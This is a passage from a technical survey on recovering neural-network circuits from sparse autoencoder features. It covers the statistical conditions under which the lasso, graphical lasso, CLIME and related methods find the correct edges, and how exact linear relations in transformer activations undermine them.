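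The requirement is milder if the readout only has to work for most inputs. Vompa (2026) showed in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a width of order s log p is enough for any one set of active features when the dictionary is random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for features that are either on or off. Their guarantees allow on the order of n / log p active features for random sets, but only √n in the worst case. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, feature distributions and error tolerances.

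Even the milder bound is not clearly met. Without noise, Vompa's formula requires about 18,300 dimensions to keep every readout within 0.5 of the truth with 99% probability. Because that formula is conservative, it helps to estimate the interference directly, assuming that the dictionary is random, each active feature has an activation of 1, and each feature's readout is its inner product with the activation vector. Interference from the 134 active features then has a standard deviation of √(134/4,608), or 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, about 220 inactive features would appear active, in addition to the 134 that are.

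A trained encoder should do better than this, because it learns its own weights and biases and because real activations vary in strength. But Vompa places standard SAEs in this linear category, and suggests that language models may store some features too densely for these SAEs to read. When the dictionary is known, iterative methods can reduce interference by comparing the reconstruction with the original activation and correcting the estimates. Interference could mislead circuit inference by adding a little of each active feature to the recorded activations of others, which can create correlations between features that are unrelated in the model.

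### When is a dictionary identifiable?

In practice the dictionary A is unknown as well. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume otherwise and turns to sparse coding, which estimates A and z together from many activation vectors. SAEs are a fast form of sparse coding. Some ambiguity in the estimates is harmless, because reordering the features, or doubling a feature's direction and halving its activation, leaves the activation vectors unchanged.

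*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that the dictionary is otherwise unique under two conditions. First, A must satisfy a lower version of restricted isometry, which prevents it from shrinking any combination of 2*s* features too much. Second, every set of *s* features must occur together, at sufficiently varied strengths. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the activations exactly with *s* active features per input is then the true one. A smaller dictionary would have to use at least 2*s* features on some inputs.

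No corpus could contain all 10⁴⁵⁷ sets in the Gemma example, so the second condition is an idealisation. Another theorem by Peng and colleagues needs less variety and allows the dictionary to be too small. It mainly requires that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other. With the right level of sparsity, a dictionary then approximately recovers the most common features, and larger dictionaries recover more of them.

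If two features always occur together, no method can separate them from the activations alone. If they often but don't always occur together, a small SAE can merge them into one direction to save space. Peng and colleagues found a feature in an SAE with 4,096 features that was active for mathematical transforms, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. An SAE with 131,072 features had separate features for these.

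A subtler ambiguity arises when one feature implies another. Suppose a "music" feature *i* is active whenever a "jazz" feature *j* is. Peng and colleagues note that, for any λ ≥ 0,

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the features' directions. The right-hand side is an equally sparse description with the same features active on the same inputs. It is therefore harmless if one only wants to know when each feature is active.

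This change of description does affect which edges we infer. Suppose a later unit copies the music feature, so its activation is zᵢ and it has no edge from jazz. In the new description, the music activation is zᵢ + λzⱼ, so the unit equals the new music activation minus λ times the jazz activation. A regression would correctly give an edge from jazz with weight −λ, and the covariance between music and jazz would also change. More data cannot determine λ. An SAE's sparsity penalty might favour a particular value, but for reasons unrelated to the model's circuit.

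### Do separately trained SAEs find the same features?

Researchers can test whether SAE features are reproducible by training SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and used the same threshold, but compared only decoder directions. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

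| Source | SAE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | 30% shared between two seeds |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, about 33,000 features | 42% shared between two seeds |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, exactly 64 active | 52% stable, 10% unstable |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, penalty on absolute activations | 81% stable, 0.3% unstable |

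The last two rows suggest that part of the problem comes from the type of SAE. The penalised SAE was more stable, but its reconstruction was worse, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%. The two were about equally sparse, with the penalised SAE averaging about 62 active features.

Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Larger dictionaries increased instability in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Discarding features that look meaningless would not solve the problem either, because many features that appeared with only one seed had good explanations in words.

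Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and looked for features that persisted as the dictionary grew. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in each of five larger ones. Pairs of SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. These results are good evidence for a common core of features. They are compatible with the lower figures for Llama, since a 4,096-feature dictionary should contain mainly the most common features, and Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist.

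In GPT-2, the unstable features were individually irreproducible, but together they spanned much the same subspace from one seed to the next, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, placing 80 features in general directions and another 20 in a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions span the same plane and each SAE learned a different set.

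Concepts with curved representations may have the same effect. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE can cover such a shape with overlapping local features in many equally good ways, so SAEs trained with different seeds divide it differently.

Instability affects a graph's edges more than its features, because an edge can reappear only if both the features it connects do. If 30% of features are shared, and sharing is independent of which features are connected, only 9% of possible edges have both ends in the second SAE. If 52% are shared, 27% of possible edges do. The important edges may reappear more often, because in GPT-2 the stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and next-token prediction.

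Even an edge between two shared features can change, because a partial correlation adjusts for all the other variables, and many of those differ between SAEs. The meaning of an edge therefore depends on which other features are in the graph. Restricting the graph to stable features would help, but it leaves out variables that may matter. Treating a reproducible subspace as a single node would also help, though the resulting circuit is coarser.

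### Recovering one unit's incoming connections

The last task in the table is the closest to inferring a circuit. The vector y lists one unit's activation on each of *n* texts, each column of A lists one upstream feature's activations on the same texts, and z contains the connection weights. Each text is one measurement, so the number of measurements is easy to increase, unlike the width of a layer. If A were a Gaussian random matrix and 50 of 131,072 upstream features had real connections, s log(p/s) would be about 390 texts.

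Actual feature activations are very different from that matrix. With 134 of 131,072 features active per token, an average feature is active on about 0.1% of tokens. In a sample of one token from each of 390 texts, such a feature has a two-in-three chance of never being active. Its column is then entirely zero, which violates restricted isometry, and no method could estimate the feature's weight. Collecting more texts solves this particular problem.

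Recording error is harder to deal with because the theorem of Candes and colleagues assumes that all the noise is in y and that A is exact. SAE activations contain interference and depend on the random seed, so here A is uncertain as well.

Researchers can choose the texts but can't set the upstream activations independently of one another, because features that occur together in language produce correlated columns. Randomly switching components off would bring the experiment closer to Donoho's setting, but it would also change how the model runs. For activations recorded without such interventions, the relevant guarantees are those for the lasso, which specify how correlated the columns can be.

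## When do the lasso and graphical lasso find the right edges?

Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. A third variable, x₃, also has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, but does not influence y. With enough data, ordinary regression of y on all three variables gives coefficients of 1, 1 and 0. The lasso gives x₃ a non-zero coefficient no matter how much data there is.

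### Why the lasso picks a variable that has no effect

At the lasso's solution, every selected variable has a covariance of exactly λ, in absolute value, with the residual, which is the part of *y* that the fit leaves unexplained. Every variable left out has a covariance of at most λ with it. Suppose the lasso selected only x₁ and x₂. The penalty would shrink both coefficients to 1 − λ, leaving the residual λx₁ + λx₂. The covariance of x₃ with this residual is 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. That exceeds λ, so this cannot be the solution. For any λ below 0.7, the solution is

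β₁ = β₂ = 1 − 1.43λ,  β₃ = 0.71λ

For λ between 0.7 and 1.2, the lasso selects x₃ alone, so no penalty gives the right pair. It selects x₃ because a coefficient of 1 on x₃ gives roughly the same predictions as coefficients of 0.6 on both x₁ and x₂, but adds 1 to the penalised sum rather than 1.2. More data lets the researcher use a smaller λ, which shrinks the false coefficient but never makes it zero.

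The general condition is called irrepresentability. Let S be the set of variables that really influence *y*. Regress a variable x_j outside S on the variables in S, multiply each coefficient by the sign of that variable's true effect on *y*, and add up the results. The sum must lie between −1 and 1 for every such x_j:

| Σ_jS (Σ_SS)⁻¹ sign(β_S) | < 1

Here Σ_SS is the covariance matrix of the variables in S, and Σ_jS contains their covariances with x_j. In the example, the sum is 1.2. If *y* were x₁ − x₂, the sum would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso would leave x₃ out. Many theorems use a stronger version of the condition that ignores the signs and requires the absolute coefficients to sum to at most 1 − ε, for some margin ε. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) credits Zhao and Yu with showing that the lasso needs the condition to recover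 the right variables with the right signs, and that a fixed margin below 1 is sufficient.

The condition is harder to meet when *y* depends on many variables. Suppose it depends on 50 uncorrelated variables, all with positive coefficients, and x_j has the same correlation with each of them. The lasso can exclude x_j only if that correlation is below 1/50, or 0.02. At 0.02, the 50 variables together explain only 2% of the variance of x_j. If the 50 effects had random signs, the signed sum of the correlations would typically be only about 0.14, well below the limit of 1, so correlations this small violate the condition only if they match the signs of the effects. An SAE feature for a broad topic might violate it if the feature tends to be active alongside many narrower features that all push a later unit in the same direction.

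Researchers cannot check irrepresentability directly, because it depends on the set of variables they are trying to find. *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) points out that the only obvious way around this is to bound the pairwise correlations. The coherence condition from compressed sensing is one such bound. It guarantees irrepresentability for every set of *s* variables if every pairwise correlation is below 1/(2*s* − 1). For *s* = 50, the bound is about 0.01.

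### One lasso per variable

*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) proposed neighbourhood selection for estimating a whole graph. The method runs a separate lasso regression of each variable on all the others and takes the selected variables as its neighbours in the conditional-dependence graph. For any pair of variables, one may be selected in the other's regression but not vice versa. One rule draws an edge only if each is selected in the other's regression, and a more permissive rule draws it if at least one is.

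Because the order of a transformer's layers is known, one can regress each unit only on units in earlier layers. The irrepresentability condition then applies to each regression separately, with the unit's parents as the true set of predictors.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that for Gaussian data the estimated graph is exactly right with probability approaching 1, even if the number of variables grows as a high power of the sample size. The result requires that each variable has few neighbours compared with the number of samples, and that the partial correlations along edges are not too small. Each variable must also have some variance left once all the others are known, which is a serious problem when some activations are exact functions of others. The last requirement is irrepresentability, which they call neighbourhood stability. They proved that if the sum exceeds 1 in absolute value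 for even one variable outside a neighbourhood, the probability of estimating that neighbourhood without false members goes to zero.

Graphs without cycles satisfy the condition if every variable has been rescaled to the same variance. Graphs also satisfy it if each diagonal entry of the precision matrix exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The opening example contains a cycle, because x₃ and *y* are both connected to x₁ and x₂.

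In one simulation, Meinshausen and Bühlmann drew 600 samples from a graph with 1,000 variables and 1,747 edges, in which no variable had more than four neighbours. Even with fewer samples than variables, each rule found 1,109 of the edges and added only 2 false ones, but it missed 37% of the true edges.

That result depended on a large penalty. Researchers often choose λ by cross-validation, which picks the value that best predicts held-out data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the best penalty for prediction is wrong for finding edges. Their counterexample has a single edge among otherwise independent variables. As the data and the number of variables grow, the prediction-optimal penalty almost certainly gives the two connected variables false neighbours. A penalty large enough to exclude them also shrinks the true coefficient, which makes predictions worse. *Inconsistency of cross-validation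 for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (2023) proves a more general result of this kind. A regression tuned for the best prediction of a unit's activation is therefore likely to give that unit too many incoming edges.

In the simulation, Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead set λ to limit the probability of joining two unconnected parts of the graph. With a 5% limit, 1,000 variables and 600 samples, a variable gets neighbours only if its sample correlation with some other variable exceeds about 0.22.

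### How many samples the lasso needs

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found the exact sample size at which the lasso starts to work when the predictors are independent Gaussian variables. If *s* of the *p* predictors have real effects, the threshold is

n = 2s log(p − s) + s + 1

For large problems, the lasso almost certainly finds the right set if *n* is a fixed proportion above this threshold and the true coefficients are large enough compared with the penalty and the noise. It almost certainly fails at any penalty if *n* is a fixed proportion below the threshold. With 10 true predictors out of 10,000, the threshold is about 195 samples. With 50 real connections among 131,072 upstream features, it is about 1,230, roughly three times the 390 from the compressed-sensing formula. In Wainwright's simulations with up to 512 predictors,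 the success rate rose steeply around the predicted threshold.

Correlated predictors make the problem harder. If the strong form of irrepresentability holds with margin ε, the leading term in Wainwright's sample-size condition grows by a factor of at least 1/ε². A margin of 0.1 therefore raises the sample size needed for the guarantee about a hundredfold, although fewer samples may be enough for recovery.

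### The graphical lasso fails on simpler graphs

Given the sample covariance matrix Σ̂, the graphical lasso chooses the positive definite matrix Θ that minimises

trace(Σ̂Θ) − log det Θ + λ × (the sum of |Θᵢⱼ| over all i ≠ j)

The first two terms measure how badly Θ fits the data under a Gaussian model. Without the penalty, the best Θ would be the inverse of Σ̂, if Σ̂ has one. The penalty guarantees a unique solution even when there are fewer samples than variables, as long as no variable is constant in the sample.

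The inverse of the solution, Θ̂⁻¹, is the fitted covariance matrix. Its diagonal matches that of the sample covariance matrix. The fitted and sample covariances differ by exactly λ for each pair that the method joins with an edge, and by at most λ for every other pair.

These rules show that the graphical lasso can fail on the earlier chain, *a* → *b* → *c*. Its exact correlations are 0.71 for *a* and *b*, 0.82 for *b* and *c*, and 0.58 for *a* and *c*. Suppose that we rescale the variables to variance 1, set λ to 0.2 and obtain the right graph. The fitted correlations along the two edges would be 0.51 and 0.62. With no edge between *a* and *c*, their fitted correlation would be the product, 0.31. This is 0.26 below the exact correlation, a larger gap than λ allows, so the graphical lasso must add a false edge between *a* and *c*.

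More data cannot correct this error, because the calculation already uses the exact correlations. The method returns the chain only when λ is between 0.52 and 0.71, but statistical theory requires λ to shrink as the sample grows. In the original units, where the variances are 1, 2 and 3, the method does not return the chain for any value of λ. Neighbourhood selection on the rescaled variables does not have this problem, because the chain has no cycles.

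The change of units matters because the penalty acts on entries of the precision matrix, which depend on each variable's scale. Arenaza, Samengo and Risau-Gusman (2026), in *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models*, note that rescaling every variable to the same variance removes this dependence but can worsen the estimate, especially when some variables have many more neighbours than others.

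*High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence* (Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues, 2008) gives two further examples, the diamond and the star. The diamond has four variables and an edge between every pair except one. The opening example becomes a diamond once *y* has its own noise, and the missing edge is between *y* and x₃. The star has a hub joined to three other variables. In the table, ρ is the correlation between variables that share an edge, except for x₁ and x₂ in the diamond, which share an edge but are uncorrelated.

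| Graph | Lasso condition holds | Graphical lasso condition holds | Graphical lasso fails with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | ρ below 0.5 | ρ below 0.207 | ρ above 0.225 |
| Star | any ρ below 1 | ρ below 0.414 | ρ above 0.5 |

Ravikumar and colleagues print 0.2017 for the diamond, but their inequality, 4ρ(ρ + 1) < 1, gives 0.2071. They take the diamond's failure point from earlier work by Meinshausen. The star's failure point follows from the same calculation as the chain's, when the penalty is small. The conditions are close to the actual failure points, so they don't just reflect a weakness in the proofs. In both graphs the lasso tolerates much stronger correlations than the graphical lasso, but Ravikumar and colleagues did not know whether it always does.

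### The theorem for the graphical lasso

The condition that Ravikumar and colleagues use is irrepresentability for pairs of variables. It involves a large matrix, Γ = Σ ⊗ Σ, with a row and a column for every pair. The entry in row (j, k) and column (l, m) is Σⱼₗ Σₖₘ. This matrix is the Hessian, or table of second derivatives, of −log det Θ at the true precision matrix. Let S now be the set of all true edges together with the diagonal entries, and let Sᶜ be the set of pairs without an edge. There must be some α, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that in every row of

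Γ_SᶜS (Γ_SS)⁻¹

the absolute values sum to at most 1 − α. Each row describes how the fitted covariance of an unconnected pair responds to changes in the fitted covariances and variances in S. In the rescaled chain, the row for *a* and *c* sums to 0.71 + 0.82 + 0.58, or about 2.1, so the condition fails badly.

The theorem also depends on the following quantities:

- *d* is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of the precision matrix, including the diagonal entry.
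- θ_min is the smallest absolute value of any entry that corresponds to an edge.
- K_Σ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of Σ, and K_Γ is the same for (Γ_SS)⁻¹.
- τ is a number above 2 that the researcher chooses to set the probability of failure.

Suppose the samples are independent, the condition holds, λ is a suitable multiple of the typical sampling error in a covariance, and *n* is large enough. Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/p^(τ−2), the estimate contains no false edges, and every estimated entry of the precision matrix is within a stated error of its true value. The estimate includes every edge whose true entry is larger than that error. If θ_min is at least twice the error, the whole graph is correct, including the sign of every edge.

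The required sample size depends on how often the variables take extreme values. For light-tailed variables, whose extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian variable's or rarer, it is of order

(d² + 1/θ_min²) τ log p

when α, K_Σ and K_Γ stay constant. For heavy-tailed variables, if all one can assume is that their moments up to order 4*m* are bounded, it is of order

(d² + 1/θ_min²) p^(τ/m)

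With 10,000 variables and τ = 3, the factor τ log p is about 28, but the corresponding factor is a million if only the first eight moments are bounded (*m* = 2). The theorem doesn't require Gaussian data.

### How the proof works

The proof uses a construction called a primal-dual witness, which starts by solving the graphical lasso problem with every false edge forced to be absent. This step requires knowing the true graph, so it can't be done in practice, but a proof can assume that knowledge. The optimality equation then determines the difference between the fitted and sample covariances for each unconnected pair. If every difference is smaller than λ in absolute value, the restricted solution also solves the original problem. Since the solution is unique, the graphical lasso must return it, and so adds no false edges. The chain in the earlier calculation failed this test with exact correlations.

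With real data, the difference for an unconnected pair has three sources. The first is the penalty, which shifts the fitted covariances of the true edges. Irrepresentability limits the effect of this shift to (1 − α)λ. The second is sampling error in the covariances, and the third is a remainder that arises because matrix inversion is not linear. If the sampling error and the remainder are each at most αλ/8, the total stays below λ. A fixed-point argument bounds the error in the estimated edges, and hence the remainder.

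The d² factor comes from the remainder, which grows in proportion to dλ². The remainder stays below αλ/8 only if λ is smaller than a constant divided by *d*. Since λ is proportional to √(log p / n), *n* must grow as d² log p.

In *From Graphical Lasso to Atomic Norms* (2025), Graczyk, Kołodziejek and colleagues found a gap in one step of this proof. Fixing it adds a factor to the bound on sampling error. They also proved a sharper theorem with a less restrictive irrepresentability condition. The original condition is still a reference point. The assumptions of *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models* (2026), which covers graphs with unmeasured variables, reduce to it when every variable is measured and the penalties are set suitably.

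### 27 billion samples

For light tails, Ravikumar and colleagues state the sample size with all its constants:

n > C₁ d² (1 + 8/α)² (τ log p + log 4)

C₁ = [48√2 × (1 + 4σ²) × (largest variance) × max(K_Σ K_Γ, K_Σ³ K_Γ²)]²

Here σ describes the tails and equals 1 for Gaussian variables. Take the most favourable values, with every variance and α, K_Σ and K_Γ all equal to 1. Then C₁ is 115,200 and (1 + 8/α)² is 81. For d = 10, p = 10,000 and τ = 3, the bound is

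115,200 × 100 × 81 × 29.0 ≈ 27 billion samples

Even this figure is too low for any graph with edges, because α, K_Σ and K_Γ can all equal 1 only if all the variables are independent of one another. The repaired proof would change the figure again.

The graphical lasso may not need the billions of samples that the theorem requires. Most of that number comes from the theorem's constants, and without them d² log p is only 921. Ravikumar and colleagues ran simulations on chains, grids and stars with 64 to 375 variables, repeating each setting 100 times. When they plotted the success rate against n / log p, the curves for graphs of different sizes coincided, as the theorem predicts. In stars with 200 variables, the required sample size grew only slightly faster than *d*, and they suspected that the d² in the theorem was an artefact of their proof. Graczyk and colleagues' bounds, however, were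 often close to the point at which recovery began to succeed in their simulations.

The theorem is therefore useful for seeing how the required sample size grows. Under light tails, it grows slowly with the number of variables, since going from 10,000 to 100 million only doubles log p. It grows much faster as edges get weaker, because halving θ_min quadruples the term that contains it. Wainwright's threshold is much more useful for estimating the number of samples itself, because the lasso provably succeeds above it and fails below it, with high probability. The 195 samples it gives for 10 true predictors out of 10,000 are for one regression with independent predictors. Neighbourhood selection must get every regression right, but Ravikumar and colleagues note that a sample of order (d + 1/θ_min²) log p is still enough if the lasso's conditions hold in each one.

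### Thresholding and the adaptive lasso

In the opening example, the covariances determine the right answer, but the penalty prevents the lasso from finding it. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013) points out that irrepresentability is a requirement of the lasso, and other methods may not need it. But every method needs true coefficients large enough to distinguish from the noise, and at least as many samples as true variables.

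The simplest remedy is to delete small coefficients. With λ = 0.1, the lasso gives the three variables in the example coefficients of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07, so any threshold between 0.07 and 0.86 recovers the right pair. Thresholding can work because the lasso's coefficients can still approach their true values when irrepresentability fails, as *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves. But thresholding deletes real but weak effects along with the false ones, and the researcher has to choose the threshold.

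The adaptive lasso runs a second regression in which each variable's penalty is inversely proportional to the size of its coefficient in an earlier fit. In the example, the penalties on x₁ and x₂ become 1.17λ and the penalty on x₃ becomes 14λ. If the second fit selects only x₁ and x₂, the covariance of x₃ with the residual is 1.4λ, far below the 14λ needed for x₃ to enter. *Adaptive Lasso for High Dimensional Regression and Gaussian Graphical Modeling* (2009) proves that this approach recovers Gaussian graphs under a condition closely related to restricted eigenvalues. Roughly, such conditions require combinations dominated by a few variables to have variance well above zero. They are weaker than irrepresentability, but they still fail when a few activations nearly determine another.

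The lasso can also be used more modestly, as a filter. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) concludes that the models the lasso produces tend to include all the true variables along with some false ones. For circuits, this would give a shortlist of edges to test by intervention, which is realistic even where exact recovery is not.

### Stability selection

Stability selection runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps only the variables that the lasso selects in most of them. This removes variables that the lasso selected because of sampling noise. It does not remove x₃ in the opening example, because with enough data the lasso selects x₃ in every half.

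One variant also changes each variable's penalty at random from run to run. It leaves x₃ out whenever the penalty on x₃ is at least 0.6 times the sum of the other two penalties, so x₃ appears in fewer runs than the true variables. Stability selection takes extra computation and can miss real effects when variables are near-duplicates. If two SAE features are almost interchangeable, the lasso may select one in some runs and the other in the rest, so both may appear in too few runs to be kept.

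### CLIME

Cai, Liu and Luo (2011), in *A Constrained ℓ1 Minimization Approach to Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation*, replaced the likelihood with a constraint in a method called CLIME. It finds the matrix Θ with the smallest sum of absolute entries, subject to every entry of Σ̂Θ − I being at most λ in absolute value. If Θ were the exact inverse of Σ̂, that difference would be zero. CLIME solves a separate linear program for each column and then sets small entries to zero.

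CLIME does not need irrepresentability. The error in each entry is of order √(log p / n) even for heavy-tailed data, provided that enough moments are bounded for the number of variables, whereas the graphical lasso's guarantee becomes polynomial in *p*. What CLIME requires instead is a bound, M, on the sum of the absolute values in each column of the precision matrix. Combining Cai and colleagues' formulas for the penalty, the threshold and the smallest detectable edge gives a sample size of order

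M⁴ log p / θ_min²

This tradeoff is poor when a unit's inputs almost completely determine its value. In the earlier example of an MLP neuron with 768 independent inputs, M is about 29 if the neuron's own noise has variance 1 and about 2,900 if the variance is 0.01. The smallest entry also grows a hundredfold, so the required sample grows by a factor of 10,000.

Cai and colleagues also compared the methods on 100 samples from random graphs with up to 200 variables, choosing λ by likelihood on separate data. In the largest graphs, where about 10% of pairs had an edge, the graphical lasso left out 66% of the absent edges and CLIME left out 82%. These graphs had about 2,000 true edges, and the graphical lasso added roughly 6,000 false ones, compared with 3,300 for CLIME. Choosing the penalty by likelihood probably contributed to these errors, for the same reason that cross-validation causes errors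 with the lasso.

### Weak coupling and ill-conditioned data

Some theorems assume a limit on the overall strength of the partial correlations instead of irrepresentability. A Gaussian graph is walk-summable if the matrix of absolute partial correlations, with zeros on its diagonal, has only eigenvalues below 1. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Graphical Model Selection* (2011) gives an algorithm that learns a class of such graphs from a sample of order log p / J_min², where p is the number of variables and J_min is the strength of the weakest edge. *Learning Some Popular Gaussian Graphical Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2019) proves that a greedy method, which adds neighbours one at a time and then prunes them, can learn every walk-summable graph with a sample size that grows only logarithmically with p.

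Neural networks can easily violate this limit. For the same MLP neuron with a noise variance of 0.01, the partial correlations between its inputs alone produce an eigenvalue of about 88. The edges between co-parents cause the violation, so regressing the neuron only on earlier units avoids it.

Arenaza and colleagues prove a result for their estimator under a different weak-coupling condition, which neither implies irrepresentability nor follows from it. The estimator penalises partial correlations instead of precision entries, so changing the variables' units does not affect the result, and it hardly shrinks large values. In simulations with 256 variables and between 32 and 4,096 samples, more than 97% of the edges it reported were real in every setting where it found any true edges. However, the objective can have several local maxima, and it has no global maximum when there are fewer samples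 than variables. The guarantee therefore requires a starting estimate that already separates true edges from false ones, which Arenaza and colleagues obtain with a heuristic.

Other recent work addresses very strongly correlated predictors. According to *Lasso and Partially-Rotated Designs* (2025), earlier studies of correlated true variables either transformed the data before running the lasso or used a different algorithm. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm that works even when some combinations of the predictors have almost no variance. The number of samples it needs barely depends on how small that variance is.

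However, the result only guarantees accurate predictions, and near-duplicate features can predict equally well even when only one of them has a real connection. It also assumes that the true variables are a random subset of the candidates, chosen independently of the candidates' correlations. In a trained network, training shapes both the connections and the correlations between activations, so there is little reason to expect the two to be unrelated.

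## What happens when some variables are exact functions of others?

Most of the theorems so far assume that each variable has noise of its own. A transformer's units have none, because the input text determines every activation exactly, apart from rounding. Language models use random numbers when they generate text, but only to pick the next token after computing the activations.

An activation can also be an exact function of other activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) finds that different prompts lead to different hidden states, which are residual-stream vectors. One such vector therefore determines the prompt and every other activation. Suppose this holds at every layer and a researcher records the complete vector at three layers. Any two of the recorded numbers come from at most two of these vectors, so setting them aside leaves at least one vector complete.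 That vector determines both numbers, so they are independent given the other recorded numbers. Strictly speaking, the conditional-dependence graph then has no edges.

Partial correlations do not always vanish in this way, because they adjust only for linear relations. Exact linear relations are the more immediate problem for methods that use covariances, and transformers have many of them.

### Singular covariance matrices

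Let *a* and *b* be independent with variance 1, and let *c* = *a* + *b* with no noise. Then *a* + *b* − *c* is always zero, so its variance is zero. A covariance matrix with such a combination is singular (it has no inverse), so there is no precision matrix.

The residual stream is a sum of the same kind. In GPT-2 small, the stream before an MLP layer, the layer's output and the stream after it each have 768 entries. Recording all three gives 2,304 variables with 768 exact linear relations. Recording the layer's 3,072 neuron activations as well adds another 768 relations, because the MLP's output is a linear function of those activations.

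Software may still return an inverse, because rounding errors can keep the computed covariance matrix from being exactly singular. The largest entries of that inverse mostly reflect the rounding. The graphical lasso has a unique solution here, but the size of its entries depends on the penalty λ. In the example, with all three variables rescaled to variance 1, the fitted precision entry for *a* and *b* is about 0.13/λ when λ is small, so halving λ doubles it. Once λ exceeds 0.23, the edge between *a* and *b* disappears.

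Leaving out redundant variables makes the matrix invertible again, but the graph then depends on which ones the researcher leaves out. Suppose *c* = *a* + *b*, and *d* equals *c* plus noise. Regressing *d* on *a* and *b* gives weights of 1 and 1, while regressing it on *b* and *c* gives 0 and 1, and both regressions fit equally well. The choice also affects how sparse the graph looks. If ten components write to one coordinate of the stream and ten others read from it, the graph has 20 edges when it includes the coordinate and 100 when it doesn't.

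### A true edge can disappear

Exact relations also break faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph. Take a chain *x* → *y* → *z* in which *y* = f(*x*) exactly. Once *x* is known, *y* is a constant, so *z* is independent of *y* given *x*, even though *y* directly influences *z*. *z* is also independent of *x* given *y*, as in any chain.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) works through what the PC algorithm does in this case. PC, a standard method, starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge whenever it finds a set of other variables given which the pair is independent. Here it deletes the edge between *y* and *z* because they are independent given *x*, and the edge between *x* and *z* because they are independent given *y*. That leaves *z* with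 no edges, although both *x* and *y* predict it.

The same thing can happen with real data. In *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, Li, Dai and colleagues ran PC on US census records for 3,000 people. The five variables were age, sex, occupation, income, and income multiplied by a constant adjustment factor. PC connected the two income variables only to each other.

Sometimes no causal graph fits. Let *y* be the mean of several variables, and let *z* be *y* plus noise. Given *y*, the separate variables add no information about *z*, and given those variables, *y* adds none either. A causal graph that represented both of these conditional independences would leave *z* unconnected to *y* and the variables, but *z* depends on them. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for a different kind of model, in which every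 variable is a function of independent background factors. The paper lists computer programs among the systems with exact relations. Its theory covers only discrete variables, and it mentions neural networks as a possible application without developing the idea.

Linear methods sometimes avoid the problem because they remove only the linear part of the dependence between variables. Let *x* be a standard Gaussian variable, let *y* equal *x* with negative values set to zero, and let *z* be *y* plus independent noise of variance 1. After linear adjustment for *x*, the correlation of *y* and *z* is 0.29, so the true edge between them remains. After linear adjustment for *y*, the correlation of *x* and *z* is 0, so there is no false edge between them.

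That success depends on *z* being linear in *y*. If *z* = *y*² instead, regressing *z* on *x* and *y* gives coefficients of −0.30 for *x* and 2.20 for *y*, so *x* appears to affect *z* directly when it doesn't. If *f* is linear, *x* and *y* are perfectly correlated, and we can't tell from these data which of them influences *z*.

### Small noise and the penalty

Covariance methods can fail well before a relation becomes exact. Heinävaara, Leppä-aho and colleagues (2016), in *On the inconsistency of ℓ1-penalised sparse precision matrix estimation*, studied the model

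y = Ax + e

where the inputs in x are independent with variance 1, and each output in y has independent noise of variance σ². They had gene regulation in mind, but one linear layer of a neural network has the same form. The precision matrix has three blocks, for pairs of inputs, input-output pairs and pairs of outputs:

Θ_xx = I + A′A/σ²,  Θ_xy = −A′/σ²,  Θ_yy = I/σ²

The last block is diagonal, so there are no edges between outputs. The first block contains the edges between co-parents. All the entries for edges grow as 1/σ² when the noise shrinks.

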